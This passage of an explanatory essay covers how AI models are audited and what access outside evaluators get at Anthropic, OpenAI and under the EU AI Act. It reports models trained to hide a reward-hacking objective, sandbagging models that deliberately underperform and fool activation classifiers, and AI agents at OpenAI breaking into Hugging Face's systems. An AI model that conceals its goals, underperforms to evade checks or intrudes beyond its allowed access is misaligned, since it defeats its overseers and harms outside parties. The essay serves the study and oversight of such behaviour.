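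Two features of the design probably made the gap between the teams wider than it would be in a real audit. Training Haiku to conceal its objective made conversation with it less useful, which hurt team 4 most. The invented documents stated the cause outright, which made the data unusually useful to the other teams. A real model's habits can come from thousands of examples that never mention them. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but its post doesn't explain why one of its rewards favoured the word.

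The experiment also included no harmless model. Every team knew it was looking for concerning behaviour, and there was some to find. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know in advance whether there is any, and these results don't show how often she would report a hidden objective that didn't exist.

### The interpretability tool and the text search

Team 1's speed depended on access to the training data as well as on interpretability. Its researcher gave Haiku a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. One of them responded to texts about biases in reward models. The researcher could tell what it responded to because people interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most strongly, and here those texts were the invented documents.

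Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a simple search program that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search program never used Haiku, so it can't have found the document by extracting knowledge hidden in the model. The sparse autoencoder may likewise have just matched one text about AI misbehaviour with others. Team 1's researcher had also looked through almost 200 features before finding the right one.

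The sparse autoencoder did have an advantage when the starting point was an example of the behaviour instead of a description. Searching with a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes, but the features active while Haiku wrote such a recipe included one for reward-model biases.

The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether chocolate became more likely, which is impossible with a text search. Anthropic concluded in its blog post that these features were "causally responsible" for the chocolate. The paper's account is more cautious. The features did affect the behaviours, but for some biases, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers did not understand why.

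This result is somewhat better for interpretability than that of the CHIVE test, where similar tools did not help predict the effects of prompt edits. But a search requiring little effort could have matched the tool's most impressive success here, and the researchers discovered this only by going back to check.

### Two further tests

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They trained it on the same invented documents, then used a simpler method to train it on pairs of better and worse answers. Like the original model, Llama exploited biases that nobody had trained it to exploit, and after further training it concealed the reason.

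Marks and colleagues found prompts that made Haiku reveal information about the biases in up to 11.4% of its responses, but the same approach almost never worked on Llama. An automated questioner, run 100 times at each stage of training, also got almost no confessions from the final version. Prompting alone therefore looks even less promising in the replication, though this partly reflects how hard the researchers trained Llama to resist it.

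Internal access looked more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder that another organisation had trained on the original Llama, without the invented documents. One feature was active where the model exploited a bias, such as when it gave a country's population for no reason or recommended a film, and also on the invented documents. Haiku's auditors used a tool built from the model's own training data, but someone might be able to connect these behaviours without one.

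But the researchers already knew the answer. In the original Llama, that feature responds mostly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so a team that didn't know what to look for might have passed over it. They ran no auditing game and say they don't know whether it would have helped in one. Since they released both the model and the data, others could now give one team only the weights and another team the weights and the data. Anthropic's experiment didn't include that comparison.

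In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a different kind of game, about sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test, perhaps to look less dangerous. One team trained five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones. Unlike Anthropic's game, this one included harmless models.

The investigators could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones. Methods that used only outputs failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations looked more promising, but the opposing team had also trained behaviours into the models that misled these classifiers. A little extra training on the test task consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so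 treating any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly implicated some of them. Access to a model's internals made more tests possible, but the investigators still needed to know what results those tests would give on an honest model.

### Arguments about deeper access

Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024 for giving auditors deeper access to models. An auditor who sees only outputs learns how the model responds to the inputs she tries, but has little basis for predicting how it will respond to others. Gradients, fine-tuning and the developer's data and documents would each help her find problems that her own prompts might miss. They also argue that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, because finding no problems through an API is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none after a full inspection.

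The auditing game supports access to training data more strongly than access to weights, since team 3 succeeded without using the weights. The sandbagging game supports both white-box access and the ability to train the model, but neither gave a reliable verdict.

The usual objection is security, because every extra person with access to a model's weights adds another way for them to leak, and a stolen model can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can analyse the weights without taking a copy, on the developer's computers or in a secure room on its premises, under a contract with penalties for leaks. Developers have since shown that this can work. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI in July and August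 2026, and that both researchers had company escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an auditor may need to publish the information that a company wants to protect. A person familiar with past negotiations made this point in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that evaluators working in their offices would take information to a rival. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A confidentiality agreement can stop evaluators from passing secrets to competitors, but it also limits what the public can learn. The most useful evidence in the auditing game was the training data, which is among developers' most closely guarded information.

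Deeper access also costs money for computing and for engineers to answer auditors' questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But an audit with poor access can waste a lot of work. The three successful teams in Anthropic's game spent a total of 42.5 researcher-hours, not counting time spent on any tools they had built beforehand, while team 4 spent more than 70 and failed.

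Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. This is a reason to settle who chooses auditors, who pays them and who can change their reports, more than a reason to keep them out. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The first arrangements therefore depended on negotiation.

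### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators already had some unusual access by then. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

In the exercise at OpenAI that summer, the two visiting evaluators had access to code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators were not allowed to reveal what it had removed.

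Pressure for something more permanent grew after July, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and too much material to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

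In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

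On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would show the information to evaluators and let them publish conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

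Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk-assessment teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

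Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more, can publish without approval, and have the same right as METR to challenge redactions.

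Excluding architecture may matter more for explaining behaviour than for assessing risk, because an evaluator who wanted to trace the computation behind an answer would need at least some knowledge of how the model is built. Training data and reinforcement learning records would be more useful for a training explanation, and NDTV doesn't list them among the exclusions.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

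A month later, on November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on the assessment: saved versions of models from during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with staff. Each has its own task:

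- Apollo Research is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, is analysing the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

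Some of this access bears directly on questions that outsiders can't answer. One claim Apollo will check is that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. It will use training data, saved versions of the models and records of changes OpenAI made during training, the kind of evidence OpenAI used to trace the goblins. Transluce will be able to read raw chains of thought, so it could compare what a model wrote before answering with what customers see.

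The terms vary a great deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own conditions, while thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of Apollo's:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts |
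| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged documents, architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Anything OpenAI declines to provide |
| What they can publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Two reports | A report on released models only |
| What the company can redact | Narrowly defined information | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
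| What they can say about redactions | Can challenge them publicly | Can explain how they affect the conclusions | Can say if they significantly affected the conclusions |

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. The unredacted report, including those results, will go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how far to trust its conclusions.

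Apollo can't publish a claim based only on what an OpenAI employee told it. It must either confirm the claim independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can report that it declined. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it harder to publish a problem that only employees know about.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can, but it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company hasn't approved in advance. Employees often know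 which questions an outsider has failed to ask. Team 4 had a similar problem in the auditing game, where it could have learned everything from the model if it had known to ask about the Oxford study.

Thezvi welcomes the assessments but notes that none has the main task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones points to a footnote where OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The relationships may deepen, and Transluce has already agreed in principle to a broader assessment in early 2027. For now, however, the assessments are short projects on subjects that OpenAI has agreed to, and they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

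### Access that a company can't refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could decline to renew the agreements. In the European Union, the AI Office has a legal right to examine a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to examine the model. A developer that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks the rules on training-data summaries.

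The Office can use this power only if it has found that the information a developer supplied is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the law, or if it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access. The formal requests that the Commission sent in August 2026 were for information, a step that normally comes before a request for access.

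Article 92 doesn't mention weights or training data. The Commission could argue that "appropriate technical means" covers weights, and it can separately demand documents about training, but a developer might contest how far either power goes. If the Commission accepted only API access, its experts would be in much the same position as team 4, except that they could ask for the documents team 4 never saw. Confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission can publish, so the public might learn very little even from a thorough official inspection.

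### People who remain outside

Most researchers don't get access through any of these arrangements. An academic can't apply to the AI Office for access to GPT-6, and unless the Commission appoints her as an expert, she has only the API and whatever the evaluators publish. She can read METR's conclusions about Claude but can't rerun the analysis on the evidence behind them. Journalists, businesses that build on the models, and people affected by the models' decisions are in the same position.

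The evaluators also focus mostly on deception, dangerous abilities and loss of control. These are sensible priorities, but nobody has embedded a team to study why a model gives cautious financial advice. If the bakery owner's bank used Claude, METR's staff might be able to examine how Anthropic had trained it to handle questions about debt. They probably couldn't read the bank's standing instructions or her conversation, because even they don't have access to customer data.
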